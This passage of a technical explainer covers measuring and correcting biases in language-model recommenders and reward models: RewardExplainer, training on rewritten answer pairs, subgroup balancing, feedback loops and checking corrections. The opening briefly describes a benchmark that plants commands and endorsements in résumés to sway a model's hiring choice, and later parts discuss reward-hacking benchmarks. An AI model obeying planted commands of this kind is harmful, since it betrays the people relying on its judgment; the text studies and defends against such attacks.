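Training more than halved the loss from endorsements but barely reduced the loss from irrelevant details. Oddly, the trained models did better when a candidate's résumé contained a command than when none did. They may have learned that the candidate with the command is always a wrong answer, which would leave fewer candidates to choose from.

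That would be a sensible response to a hidden command, but similar behavior could be unfair elsewhere. Because the researchers always added the text to a weaker candidate, never to the best one, a model could score well by rejecting anyone with an endorsement. The benchmark wouldn't show that the model would also reject a strong candidate whose former boss had written a real one. A better design would add the text equally often to the best candidate and to weaker ones, much as Xu and colleagues gave the same example several different names.

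### Training on rewritten answers

*RewardExplainer* covers everything from proposing a bias to correcting it, but for reward models rather than recommenders. It trains a separate language model, the explainer, to describe why a reward model scored one answer above another. The explainer first learned from explanations written by GPT-4o, then proposed its own mechanisms, which are specific features such as bullet points or a restatement of the question.

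GPT-5.4 mini tested each mechanism by adding it to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. A mechanism passed if adding it raised the reward model's score and removing it lowered the score. The researchers trained the explainer to prefer mechanisms that passed over those that failed. On new pairs scored by one reward model, FsfairX, 48% of the best explainer's mechanisms passed, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's. The test is lenient, because a quarter of the mechanisms would pass by chance if every edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score.

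To find biases, the researchers kept the mechanisms that passed, but only those from pairs where the reward model disagreed with people. GPT-5.5 then merged similar mechanisms. Besides the preference for polished language, the six biases for the reward model RM-Mistral included padding, overly assertive wording and repeating the user's details back to them.

The researchers started with an existing collection of answer pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. GPT-4o rewrote rejected answers to contain one of the biases while keeping their quality the same. A second call to GPT-4o checked that the preferred answer was still better and that only the rejected one showed the bias. For RM-Mistral, 775 of 3,000 pairs passed this check and a length limit. The researchers trained the reward model on a mix of these and an equal number of ordinary pairs. For comparison, they trained another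 copy on the same total number of pairs, all of them ordinary.

The scores below are percentages. The first two tests measure resistance to bias, and JudgeBench measures general ability to pick the better answer.

| Reward model | Training | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | None | 70.2 | 62.6 | 58.6 |
| FsfairX | Ordinary pairs | 74.8 | 65.1 | 59.4 |
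| FsfairX | Half rewritten pairs | 77.8 | 70.4 | 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral | None | 70.2 | 69.0 | 63.5 |
| RM-Mistral | Ordinary pairs | 76.2 | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| RM-Mistral | Half rewritten pairs | 78.7 | 74.5 | 62.2 |
| Skywork | None | 76.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 |
| Skywork | Ordinary pairs | 77.6 | 76.4 | 71.5 |
| Skywork | Half rewritten pairs | 78.0 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

Without the comparison group, the rewritten pairs would look much more effective than they were. Ordinary pairs alone produced at least 60% of the improvement on RewardHackBench for every model. The rewritten pairs helped more on JudgeBiasBench, where they added 5.3 points for FsfairX and 4.4 for RM-Mistral beyond the gain from ordinary pairs. For Skywork, the newest of the three models, they added only 0.3 points on JudgeBiasBench and 0.4 on RewardHackBench, differences small enough that they could easily be due to chance.

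The rewritten pairs helped with only some kinds of bias. On RewardHackBench's questions about superficial features, RM-Mistral scored 83.3% after training on a mixture that included them and 86.4% after training on ordinary pairs. On questions about flattery, the mixture raised its score slightly, from 77.6% to 78.6%, while ordinary pairs lowered it to 72.4%.

This training data has the same imbalance as the recruitment cases, because the bias appears only in rejected answers. A reward model could learn to penalise every polished answer instead of ignoring polish. The ordinary pairs may limit this, since some of their preferred answers are presumably polished too. An auditor could check by adding polish to good answers and seeing whether their scores fall.

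### When the labelling model shares the bias

A language model that writes training examples may have the bias those examples are meant to remove. The recommender-agent benchmark did not cover Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it did cover the related Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy in paper review fell from 92.5% to 60.0% when a weaker paper included a claim of prestigious backing. GPT-4o, which both wrote and checked the rewritten answers for RewardExplainer, chose the wrong answer in 75% of the deliberately difficult pairs in JudgeBench-Pro.

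How much this matters depends on what the model contributes. In the recruitment cases, the researchers had built the candidate pools, so they knew the best candidate without relying on Gemini. For RewardExplainer, the original preferences came from existing data. If GPT-4o favored polished language, it might have judged a polished rewrite to be better than the preferred answer, and the researchers would have discarded the pair. The training set would have lost some of its most useful examples, but it wouldn't have taught the reward model to prefer polish.

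The risk is greater when the labelling model chooses the winner. If it prefers formal writing, the ranker will learn the same preference from its choices, and more examples won't help. Using a labelling model from another developer may help, but models from different developers often share biases. It is safer to take the right answer from people or from the design of the experiment, and to use the language model only to write the variations.

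### When training fixes only the listed form

Training can also remove only the forms of a bias that appear in the examples. A recruiter model that has learned to discount praise from a chief executive may still favor a candidate with a famous co-author. The recommender-agent study did not test its trained models on types of bias missing from the training data.

RewardExplainer offers some evidence that training can generalise. JudgeBiasBench and RewardHackBench came from separate projects, so the tests did not simply repeat the rewritten pairs, although two RewardExplainer researchers had also worked on RewardHackBench. FsfairX's scores rose in all five of RewardHackBench's categories, including answers with broken reasoning and answers that strayed from the question. But the categories overlap with the biases used in training, and training on ordinary pairs also raised scores in some of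 them. The researchers could have measured generalisation properly by leaving one bias out of the training data and then testing the model on it.

### Choosing which groups to balance

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* that trying to correct a group's disadvantage by balancing the data for that group can backfire. They trained image and text classifiers on data that contained a misleading clue. One classifier was trained to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Most of the training images with fluid also showed a pacemaker, and most of those without fluid did not, so the classifier could do well by detecting pacemakers. This shortcut was more reliable for one sex than the other, so the classifier's accuracy differed between men and women.

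Across four datasets, balancing the data by sex, or by the equivalent attribute in the other tasks, reduced performance in 10 of 16 experiments and left the misleading clue in place. Balancing the combinations of clue and correct answer worked much better, because it gave the classifier enough cases where the clue was wrong. The next table shows results, averaged over two training methods, for the groups the researchers wanted to treat equally.

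| What the training balanced | Accuracy for the worse-off group | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| The groups themselves | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Clue and correct answer | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Clue, correct answer and group | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

A ranker that favours older authors because they write about news may have a similar problem. Adding more young authors to its training data could leave the preference for news unchanged. Training on examples in which equally useful posts about news and other topics rank equally would address the cause. Nobody has shown that the results for classifiers apply to language model rankers, but they are a good reason to find out how a bias works before choosing what to balance.

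Alloula and colleagues also found that balancing clue and answer helped less once more than 10% of the group labels were wrong, but the two methods that reweighted the data still beat no correction. However, the researchers introduced those errors at random, whereas a language model's errors often depend on the content of a post and could do more harm.

### Model-written data in a feedback loop

Some recommenders use a language model to predict which of two items with no clicks a user would prefer, then add the prediction to the training data as if the user had clicked. A preference introduced by such model-written data can strengthen over time, because recommenders usually retrain on what users click, and users can click only on what they see.

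Park, Lee and Lee (2026) simulated the long-term effects in *EchoTrace*. They divided a record of real user activity at a cut-off date, trained a recommender on the earlier part, and split the later part into periods. In each period, the system recommended as many items to each active user as that person had actually consumed. The researchers added these recommendations to the data before the next period began.

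They found that language model components could amplify popularity bias, the tendency to over-recommend already popular items. Over time, the recommendations also became more polarised and self-reinforcing. Model-written data meant to improve a recommender can therefore introduce a different bias.

The basic simulation assumes that users consume everything the system recommends, which probably exaggerates the feedback. Park and colleagues also built a version that mixes recommendations with users' real choices. An operator can do something similar by marking which training examples a model wrote, limiting their share, and regularly adding choices that people made from randomised lists.

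### Checking a correction

A correction should first reduce the target bias on inputs not used to develop it. The operator should run the old and new versions of the model on the same fresh inputs, because reported effects tend to be overestimates, and a second test will often show a smaller effect even if the model hasn't changed.

A corrected model may still be biased even if the effect is no longer statistically significant. In the earlier example, formal writing raised loan approvals by 3.5 points in 2,000 pairs. Suppose a corrected model shows an effect of 0.5 points in another 2,000 pairs, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.0 to 2.0. More than half of the original bias could remain. The test should also include new wordings of the attribute and apply them to both strong and weak items. If formal writing now lowers a good application's chance of approval, the correction has gone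 too far.

Accuracy should be checked separately, since it fell in Llama's job recommendations. The operator should decide in advance how much accuracy it is willing to lose and use a test large enough to detect that loss. JudgeBench has only a few hundred pairs, so it can't reliably detect the changes of about one point that RewardExplainer produced.

The operator should then repeat the tests for other biases, including candidates that had no significant effect before, because a correction can make bias worse. For example, Gemma's gender gap in job recommendations grew after a warning meant to make the recommendations fairer. A strict threshold for significance is less suitable here than in the original search, because missing a new bias may be worse than investigating a false alarm. The operator can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure and retest anything that looks suspicious.

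Finally, if the correction relied at all on labels written by a model, someone has to check the result against verified labels. A small sample can be enough to detect a large error. In the re-ranking example, members of group A made up 50% of the list according to the model's labels. If the operator collected verified answers from 100 randomly chosen authors across many such lists, about 36 would be members, with a margin of error of roughly nine percentage points, which is enough to show that the lists were not balanced.
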